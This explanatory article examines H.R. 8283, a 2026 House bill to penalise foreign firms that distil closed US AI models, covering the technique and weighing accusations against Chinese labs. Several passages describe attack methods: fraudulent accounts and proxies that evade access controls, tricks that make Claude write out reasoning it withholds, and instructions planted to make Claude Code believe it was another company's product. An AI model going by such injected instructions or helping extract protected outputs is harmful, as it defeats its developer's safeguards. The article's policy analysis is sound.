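# The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283): the House bill to sanction Chinese and Russian firms that copy US AI models

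## What is the bill, and what does it mean to copy an AI model by asking it questions?

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) is a U.S. House bill aimed at foreign companies that copy American artificial intelligence (AI) models by asking them questions and training their own models on the answers. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026, with John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, as original cosponsor. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from threatening national security by extracting the key technical features of closed American models. Federal agencies would have to identify the companies that do this, with a focus on China and Russia, publish their names and consider penalizing them. The first press report, Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese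 Firms* (2026), appeared that evening and was based on a draft of the bill. The bill was not law as of 15 November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

The penalties would come from two existing bodies of law, export controls and sanctions. Export controls limit which goods, software and technology may leave a country and who abroad may receive them. Sanctions forbid a country's own people and firms to deal with a foreign party, and often freeze any property that party has within the country's jurisdiction. In AI, the familiar export controls are those on chips. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a June press release from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, describes the US limits on selling adversaries the advanced semiconductors that developers need to train the best models.

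Under H.R. 8283 as Huizenga introduced it, the government could name a company without imposing export restrictions or sanctions, because a committee of agencies votes on the restrictions and the President "may" impose sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), is therefore somewhat too firm in saying that offenders "would be subject to export controls and sanctions". The estimate covers the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written after that approval, also treats the sanctions as discretionary.

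The conduct behind these penalties takes more explaining than the penalties do, because the copier never gets hold of the thing it copies.

### Closed models and open weights

Mechanically, a language model is a very large formula that takes in text and calculates a probability for every word that might come next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A program picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The numbers in the formula are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which is very expensive. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how the formula combines them (the architecture) and enough hardware can run the model without involving its developer.

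The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file. In a November report written jointly with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) emphasizes that anyone has little control over the model afterwards, because a user can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

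Many of the most advanced American models are closed. The bill's three-part definition of a "closed-source AI model" describes the ordinary business arrangement fairly well. The owner keeps private the weights and any other technical information needed to recreate the model. Terms of service or another contract govern its use. Customers can reach it only through an application programming interface (API) or another interface the owner controls, and they cannot obtain, modify or host the model themselves unless the owner specifically allows it.

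An API lets one program communicate with another. The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet to the owner's computers, which run the model and send back a reply. The weights stay on the owner's computers. A chat window on a website does much the same for a person typing by hand, but an API lets a script send thousands of prompts. To get an account, the customer accepts terms of service, which may limit the countries where people can use the model and may forbid customers to train a rival model on its replies. This closed arrangement protects the weights, but the owner has to give customers the replies because those are what it sells.

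### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model being trained the student. In the cases that concern Congress, the teacher is a closed American model, and the student belongs to another party whose only access to the teacher is through one or many accounts. The attraction is price. Eastland explains that the student can reproduce abilities of the teacher, often at a much lower cost than the teacher's developer paid. American developers fear that such imitations will undercut them.

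The engineers first write or collect prompts that exercise the skill they want the student model to have. To improve its programming, they might use several thousand faulty programs, each with a request to find and fix the error. A script sends the prompts to the teacher model and stores each reply with its prompt. Some replies will be wrong or useless, but the engineers can discard many of those without reading them, for example by running the repaired programs to see whether they work. The remaining prompts and replies form a set of worked examples.

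The engineers then train the student, usually an already working language model, on the set, perhaps several times over. At each example, the training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's reply a more probable response to that prompt. Afterwards the engineers test the student on fresh prompts and collect more examples where it still fails. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, cites AI and cybersecurity experts in reporting that the campaigns against US models involve thousands and sometimes millions of prompts.

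### Matching probabilities and predicting text

"More probable" has an exact meaning here, and it depends on what the copier can see. Take some point in a text, and let T(w) be the probability that the teacher gives to w as the next word and S(w) the probability that the student gives to it. If the teacher's probabilities are visible, the engineers can make the student match them directly. They adjust its weights so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

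loss = −Σ T(w) · ln S(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary, and ln is the natural logarithm. Training adds up this loss over all the points in all the texts. For a given teacher, the loss is lowest when S equals T.

Suppose the text so far is "The old bridge is made of" and, for simplicity, only three words can follow. The teacher gives stone 0.6, steel 0.3 and wood 0.1. Before training, the student gives stone 0.2, steel 0.3 and wood 0.5. The student's loss is −(0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.5), or about 1.40. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, which the student would reach by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly. To get there, it must move probability from wood to stone and leave steel unchanged, and this one example provides the information for all three adjustments.

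An outsider usually has no such view. The interface returns the words of the reply without the probabilities behind them, and the engineers then do what developers do with any other text, which is to train the student to predict each next word. If the reply consists of the words w1, w2 and so on up to wn, the loss is

loss = −[ln S(w1) + ln S(w2) + … + ln S(wn)]

where each S is the probability that the student gives to that word after the prompt and all the earlier words of the reply.

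Say the prompt asks for 12 times 15, and the teacher replies "120 + 60 = 180". Counting each number and sign as one word, the reply has five words, and the student gives them, in order, the probabilities 0.10, 0.80, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.50. The loss is 2.30 + 0.22 + 1.39 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 4.71. The product of the probabilities is 0.009, so the untrained student would have produced this reply less than one time in a hundred. Nearly half of the loss comes from the opening "120", where the teacher has split 15 into 10 and 5 and multiplied 12 by the 10 first. Training therefore corrects the student most at the step it was least likely to take. A reply of just "180" would have given the student the result without the method. This is why a copier would want replies that show their working, and why Johnson includes a model's reasoning, along with its answers, in the material that copiers train on.

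Seeing only the text costs the outsider something, though less than one might expect. In the bridge example a single reply of "stone" gives a loss of 1.61, and it pushes the student away from steel as well as from wood, although steel is a perfectly good continuation by the teacher's own probabilities. But let the outsider ask ten times and get stone six times, steel three times and wood once. The average loss is then 1.40, the same figure as before, and the average push on the student's weights is the same too. Text is a noisy sample of the information that the probabilities would have given outright, and the cure for noise is more text. (The equality is exact only if the service draws its words straight from the teacher's probabilities. If the owner has tilted the draw towards the likelier words, the student ends up matching the tilted version.)

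### Why distillation is different from stealing the weights

None of this gives the copier the teacher's weights, though the bill's sponsor and even its text blur this point. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, a local radio station's report, has Huizenga describing attacks in which companies or governments copy components "like model weights and architectures", and quotes him as saying, "It's called model extraction, or distillation". The bill's opening statement of the views of Congress also lists weights and architectures among the capabilities that foreign firms acquire through "model extraction attacks", its legal term for the unauthorized kind of copying.

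A copier who sends prompts and gets text back acquires neither of these. The newsletter writer dianawolftorres writes in *The Behavioral Leak* that, in a case the American developer Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, replies to a large volume of prompts went into training data elsewhere, with no report of stolen weights and no leak of source code.

In weight theft, a hacker breaks into the owner's servers and copies the model's weights, or an employee with access takes them. The thief then has the model itself, with all the abilities it had at the time, and no longer needs the owner's API. A distilled student, by contrast, is a different model with its own weights, and it may be smaller than the teacher and have a different design. It resembles the teacher on the kinds of tasks the prompts covered, but perhaps not very closely on others.

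Copying a model through its replies also calls for different defences than stealing its weights. Encryption, guarded servers and staff vetting protect the weights, but they don't stop a customer from saving the replies. The owner can instead enforce its contract with the customer, close accounts and look for signs of copying in the pattern of queries. The "theft" in the bill's title therefore refers to taking an ability that the owner still has afterwards.

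### Permitted distillation

Distillation is also an everyday technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying the company's Claude models, calls it "widely used and legitimate". It gives the example of leading developers distilling their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A large model is slow and costly to run, and a small one trained on its outputs may be good enough for most requests. Because the developer has the large model's weights, it can train the small model to match the large one's probabilities directly, instead of using only its text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, subject to the licence, and the owner of a closed model can permit an outsider to train on its replies.

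The American government accepts that distillation itself can be legitimate. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the three agencies, in an advisory of 8 September 2026 that named six Chinese companies, described distillation as a legitimate technique and objected to the misuse of accounts and the evasion of developers' controls. The bill likewise calls training that keeps to the owner's terms "a legitimate research method". Since neither condemns the technique, which involves the same calculation whether or not it is authorized, the objection must be to the lack of permission and the manner of access.

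Looser definitions in the public debate obscure the difference between legitimate distillation and attacks. Hansen describes distillation as "using false accounts", which would make every instance of it fraud. Johnson defines a distillation attack too broadly, as training one model on the outputs and reasoning of another. Taken literally, that includes any company that uses distillation to make a smaller version of its own model.

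Eastland's account is more accurate. She says developers tolerate distillation for training smaller and less advanced systems, but that using it to replicate a leading model without authorization breaks their terms. Many uses fall between these two cases. For example, a shop might have a closed model sort ten thousand customer emails by topic, then train its own small program on the results. The shop would have distilled the model, but whether it had also broken its contract would depend on how the model's owner worded the terms and on what counts as a rival.

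A second bill in Congress would start with this difficulty. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed in October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance against distillation attacks by foreign entities. Johnson points out that the institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing and collaboration around open models.

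## What evidence is there that Chinese or Russian firms copied US models?

American developers and government agencies have publicly accused at least eight Chinese companies, but no Russian ones, of distilling closed American models. There is fairly strong evidence that several of the Chinese firms used American models on a huge scale and in violation of the developers' terms, but weaker evidence that any particular Chinese model got its abilities from a particular American one.

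Most of this evidence consists of the developers' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. The logs show directly that somebody sent a model millions of prompts, but the developer has to infer who it was from network addresses, payment details and similar traces. The developer normally cannot see what the customer did with the replies, because that happened on the customer's own computers. The developers also compete with the firms they accuse and would gain from penalties on them. This doesn't suggest that they invented the campaigns, but it is a reason to examine the evidence each developer presented.

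### Suspicions about DeepSeek in 2025

The accusations began with DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by High-Flyer. In early 2025 it released models that rivalled some of the best American ones, according to a Reuters report in The News. One of them, R1, works through a problem in writing before it answers. Soon afterwards, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began privately raising concerns about distillation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

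Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House select committee on China in April 2026, called DeepSeek's R1 model the product of the "first highly publicized distillation attack". He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. That description doesn't establish that DeepSeek copied a US model, since external data can mean almost anything that DeepSeek did not write itself. In material published with their September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but accepted that the web pages they had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

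Anyone can question a Chinese model and notice that it words its answers like ChatGPT, or even introduces itself as ChatGPT. But the model could have picked up these habits either from a deliberate campaign to copy ChatGPT or from the open web, which has contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing since 2023. Telling the two apart requires knowing who was querying OpenAI's service, and only OpenAI and its business partners have those records.

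### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in February 2026

OpenAI described some of those records in a memo to the select committee on 12 February 2026. It wrote that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, such as by sending requests through outside routing services that hid their origin. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models automatically for distillation. The News reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI made the memo public, and *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), treated it as new evidence.

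The memo offered stronger evidence than the suspicions of 2025 because it described what people did, not just how much one model resembled another. But its claims depend on the link between the accounts and the employees, which readers have to take OpenAI's word for. A script for collecting outputs also doesn't show which model DeepSeek trained on them.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group also published a report in February. It described one attempt to extract the reasoning of Gemini, Google's model, using more than 100,000 prompts, but did not name the party responsible. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. Later summaries go further than this report. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released information about attacks by Chinese firms. Mahmood, who cites Google's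 report, said that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies.

The most detailed of the three disclosures, as Toner notes, came from Anthropic on 23 February. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about one per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the company that had alarmed Washington.

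The content of DeepSeek's prompts is stronger evidence than their number. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which is useful for training a model by rewarding its better attempts. It also asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, in ways that would satisfy a censor. Few other customers are likely to want such rewrites in bulk, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted them to teach its own models to steer away from forbidden subjects.

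Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The timing of the campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans. This is better evidence than the fact that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, since ordinary customers also switch to new models. For Moonshot, Anthropic relied partly on details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

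Outsiders can look up a product plan or a staff profile, but they cannot see the traffic that Anthropic compared with it. Anthropic published one sample prompt, which it wrote to resemble the real ones. In it, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Nothing about the prompt is suspicious on its own, but Anthropic says variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

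### Washington takes up the accusation

In the weeks after Huizenga introduced his bill, the executive branch began making the same accusation. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, issued memorandum NSTM-4 on foreign distillation, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. According to TechRadar, the State Department sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named two months earlier. TechRadar also reported an earlier denial by the Chinese embassy in Washington. Unless the department had its own evidence, the cable adds official weight to the accusation but does not confirm it.

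That month, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The investigation was also to examine whether Chinese laboratories had taken capabilities from American ones.

In late June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, of distilling its models. Anthropic called the campaign the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (quoted in Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). It counted 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks. Piyush Sharma, the head of a cybersecurity company, argued that so many exchanges were plainly meant to replicate the model.

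A large number of exchanges with Claude cannot by itself show that a company was copying the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese users often reach it through proxy services, resellers that pass their requests on from accounts elsewhere. Anthropic reported in February that one such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The exchanges could therefore come from one company collecting training data or from many programmers who want help with their work. Anthropic has to tell them apart by looking at the content of the requests.

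### Did Moonshot build Kimi K3 from Fable?

The accusation that drew the most attention in the summer came on 22 July, when Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable, which Anthropic had recently released, to develop its own Kimi K3. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that let it avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. He also accused the company of training its models on GB300 servers, which contain advanced American chips. That would matter for export controls, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot copied Fable.

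Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew, according to Johnson (2026) in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. Moonshot said on its website that K3 performs near the level of the best models, though behind Fable and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. A model might well reach that level with or without learning from Fable, so comparing scores cannot show whether K3 was copied from it.

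The government repeated the claim in its 8 September advisory on Chinese distillation, where the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) and StepFun, a Shanghai company that Anthropic had not named. The agencies say the six companies together took billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say MiniMax planted instructions meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, believe it was a MiniMax product.

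These agencies can in principle combine several developers' logs with intelligence that no company has, so their agreement with Anthropic is some evidence for its claims. But in what they published about DeepSeek and Moonshot, they mostly listed the American models and skills that each company targeted, without giving evidence for each item.

Some of the advisory's entries are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on a dozen or so American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had been out since January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later work, but it could not have used them in the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so learning from it would not be extraction from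 a closed model. These mistakes do not discredit the main accusation, but they suggest caution about relying on any single line of the advisory, including the one about Fable and K3.

### Seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gives a much fuller account and covers campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since the February disclosure. The table lists the new counts of exchanges beside the earlier ones, and each figure is a minimum.

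| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none | |
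| SenseTime | none | none | |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot's count covers all three months. Anthropic's latest figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile with its June figures. It now counts five times as many exchanges, which may be because the new count covers a longer period. It earlier reported 25,000 accounts but now describes two main pools, the first of nearly 5,000, and does not explain the difference.

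Not every exchange is a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. It relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but it was also using Claude to serve its customers. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted.

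Anthropic's best evidence that the companies wanted training data is their effort to extract Claude's reasoning. An ordinary customer wants the answer and would have little reason to go to this trouble. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning because it is what a copier most wants. Claude instead returns a coded reference, which Anthropic's servers can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning between markers before answering. A laboratory that Anthropic does not name tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

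The companies also seem to have revealed a good deal about themselves to Anthropic by using Claude as a programmer. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. A developer usually can't see what customers do with a model's replies, but here Anthropic largely could, because the prompts contained the companies' plans for using them. This is probably how Anthropic can say that Alibaba used Claude's output for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, the evidence is about as good as a developer could hope to get, but Anthropic has not published the code, so outsiders can't check it.

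Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax are accused of obtaining Claude's responses in different ways. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, saved customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and sent the same requests to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model to collect these requests, because most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

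The September evidence against MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges with those models. That may be right, but a business that just wanted to profit from demand for American models would look similar from the outside. Anthropic doesn't name the shell company, so nobody else can examine the service.

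Anthropic's report offers little support for Kratsios's claim that Kimi K3 derives from Fable. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributes with high confidence targeted its Opus-class models, and its account of Moonshot mentions neither Fable nor K3. It says only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or the even more restricted Mythos models. The only such case it describes is Zhipu's attempt to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, which Zhipu abandoned because of the safeguards. Moonshot could still have obtained Fable's replies through accounts that Anthropic never traced, or from a reseller. But the public case for the claim rests on the government's word, and Anthropic's most detailed report provides no evidence for it.

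Anthropic published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* on 12 October 2026, mainly to announce that new countermeasures had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. It again cited Zhipu as an example, writing that the company had distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. According to the September report, Zhipu gave up on Fable and then directed its main effort at the top model of another American developer, which Anthropic does not name. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers, so Anthropic's account of the campaign against its competitor is indirect and rests partly on those grading requests.

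### The House investigation

The joint investigation ended with a report on 20 November. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms are helping to supply the data on which Chinese developers train. The first part is a stronger claim than saying that Chinese firms copied American models, because a company can distil a model millions of times and still owe most of its progress to other things.

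The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee and his fellow chairman describe their sources in the report's foreword. Their committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies can describe how Americans use Chinese models, but they are poorly placed to know how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained one. For the claim of copying, the chairmen cite "federal investigations" and list the September advisory among their research. The committees also consulted American developers. To the extent that the finding relies on these sources, it repeats existing accusations and should not count as separate confirmation of them. The committees also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they could publish.

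The chairmen also mention a public test in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cybersecurity. The result is good evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show where Zhipu got the ability. Evidence of that has to come from Anthropic's logs.

### Russia

The bill names Russia as well as China, but none of these accusations concerns a Russian developer. All seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report and all six companies in the agencies' advisory are Chinese.

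Russians do appear elsewhere in Anthropic's report. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude to help break into Ukrainian and European government systems, which is misuse of a model but not an attempt to copy it. In another case, a technician working with data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence apparently believed the requests were going to DeepSeek. DeepSeek passed them to Claude, along with live login details for a Russian government database. The Russian side was the customer in that case, not the one doing the copying, and its data ended up in the United States.

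Based on the published record, Congress would be responding to specific accusations against Chinese firms but including Russia as a precaution. Russian firms could still be distilling American models without anyone having noticed or reported it.

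## How much does copying help a rival developer?

H.R. 8283 calls model extraction attacks "a short cut" to advanced AI for foreign adversaries. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill in June 2026, goes further, arguing that China gets round American chip controls by distilling closed models "instead of building its own". Experiments support the bill's wording for some skills and some stages of training, but they do not support FDD Action's claim, because a developer that distils a model still has to build its own.

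### What a student can learn from text

Style is the easiest thing to copy. A student model that learns to predict a teacher model's words picks up its phrasing and format, and sometimes calls itself by the teacher's name. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper from Berkeley, found that imitation gave a student little beyond this. Training on six times as much imitation data barely improved a model with 13 billion weights. But the teacher models of 2023 mostly gave short answers, while newer ones write out long chains of reasoning, which give a student much more to learn from.

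*s1* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 examples from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model that showed its reasoning at the time. The trained model scored 56.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Google soon hid the reasoning. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo 3, suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Google did this because it feared distillation.

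A student can also learn to use tools. An agent is a model that works through a task by running commands, opening files and reacting to the results. The record of one session can serve as a training example, from which the student learns to predict the teacher's next action just as it learns to predict the next word. Anthropic says MiniMax wanted these skills from Claude.

The teacher can also label data without supplying any text for the student to imitate. For example, it might grade a million answers so that the developer can discard the bad ones. Lambert says most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, in which many queries yield a small amount of good training text.

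### Experiments with reasoning and agents

Three groups have published detailed before-and-after results. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to reason about mathematics, code and science. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on agent sessions. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA did the same in *Open-SWE-Traces*. In the table, SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software faults, Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work at a command line, and GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions.

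| Experiment | Student (billions of weights) | Examples | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Instruct (7) | 1.2 million | AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| same | same | same | GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3 (32) | 100,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| same | same | same | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen3 Instruct (30) | about 100,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0 | 56.0 |
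| same | Qwen3 Coder (30) | 207,489 | SWE-bench Verified | 51.6 | 61.7 |

These are large gains for so little training, but they seem to be smaller when the student is already strong. In the last two rows, the general-purpose model gained 34 points, while the one that already specialized in programming gained 10 from twice as many examples. Both stayed below their teachers, which scored 72.0 and 80.2. The accused Chinese companies start with far stronger models than any of these students, so they probably gain less on skills their models already have.

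The gains were also uneven. Guha and colleagues' student model did not improve on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where its score went from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* reports that two small models at first got worse at competitive programming as the amount of distilled data grew, then improved steadily.

The strongest model is often not the best one to copy. Raoof and colleagues compared five models as teachers, training student models on their outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest teacher on their tests, produced the weakest students. The best teacher was GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model from Zhipu. One possible reason is that OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning.

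All the teachers behind the table's results were Chinese open-weight models. The practice has continued. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (October 2026) describes a training set of about 430,000 agent sessions, most of them from Zhipu's GLM-5.2. A rival developer can therefore learn a good deal without directly using a closed American model. American models may still contribute indirectly, because Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba have all been accused of distilling Claude, and their open models may pass on some of what they learned from it.

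### What the student still needs

Every student in these experiments was already a working language model, and building one from nothing is a much bigger job. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It later refined R1 on 804,745 worked examples, which came mostly from its own models and averaged 5,355 tokens. Those examples total 4.3 billion tokens, or about 0.03 per cent of the amount used to train V3.

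The developer also needs reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and training makes its successful attempts more probable. In DeepSeek's method, the model tries each question 16 times and a program checks the answers. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewards correct formatting.) Training then depends on how far each attempt stands out from the group:

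advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training pushes the model towards what it did in the successes. If all 16 fail, all the attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

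Distillation helps most when a model rarely solves a problem on its own. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all of 16 attempts about 98 per cent of the time. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in ten, it will fail all 16 only about 19 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning can then raise the rate further.

Raoof and colleagues saw this pattern in a model with 8 billion weights, which averaged 2.7 per cent on three agent tests. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average to only 3.6 per cent. Training on distilled examples raised it to 15.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 21.7 per cent. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that 920 distilled examples improved a small model more than reinforcement learning applied directly.

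A developer with a stronger base model may not need to copy. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3 without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The finished R1, after several more stages of training, scored 79.8 per cent. This is good evidence that DeepSeek could train a model to reason without copying another one, but it is imperfect because V3's training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models.

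A developer also can't take the attempts used in reinforcement learning from a teacher model. The student model has to generate them, because the training corrects what the student tends to do. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing in this stage. Raoof and colleagues used 160 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to train the small model on 10,000 examples. Their main reinforcement learning run took about 1,100 GPU-hours on older chips.

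### What the text would cost

A rough calculation shows why copying is attractive. In February, Anthropic reported a total of about 16 million exchanges. If, for illustration, each reply had 1,000 tokens and output cost $15 per million tokens, the replies would contain 16 billion tokens and cost $240,000.

DeepSeek has put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. The replies don't replace the base model, V3, so it is fairer to compare their cost with that of R1's extra training. By that measure they are not cheap, though they would cost about 4 per cent as much as training V3.

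The biggest uncertainty is the length of an exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. At $15 per million, those would cost $2.25 million to $6 million. This is probably too high, because many of the tokens in an agent session are prompt tokens, which developers charge less for. Buyers may also get discounts from resellers. DeepSeek's figures, the other side of the comparison, cover chip rental for training but leave out salaries and the earlier experiments that led to V3.

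The comparison also leaves out the main alternative to a teacher model, which is paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that American laboratories spend billions of dollars on such experts. The essay argues that Chinese laboratories could hire them too but, like Zyphra itself, prefer to use models because models are far cheaper and less trouble.

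Copying also saves chips. A company that queries Claude uses Anthropic's computers to generate its training data, so it can keep its own scarce chips for other work. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power. FDD Action is right about chip controls to this extent, but the company still needs chips for its base model and for reinforcement learning.

### How much of China's progress came from distillation?

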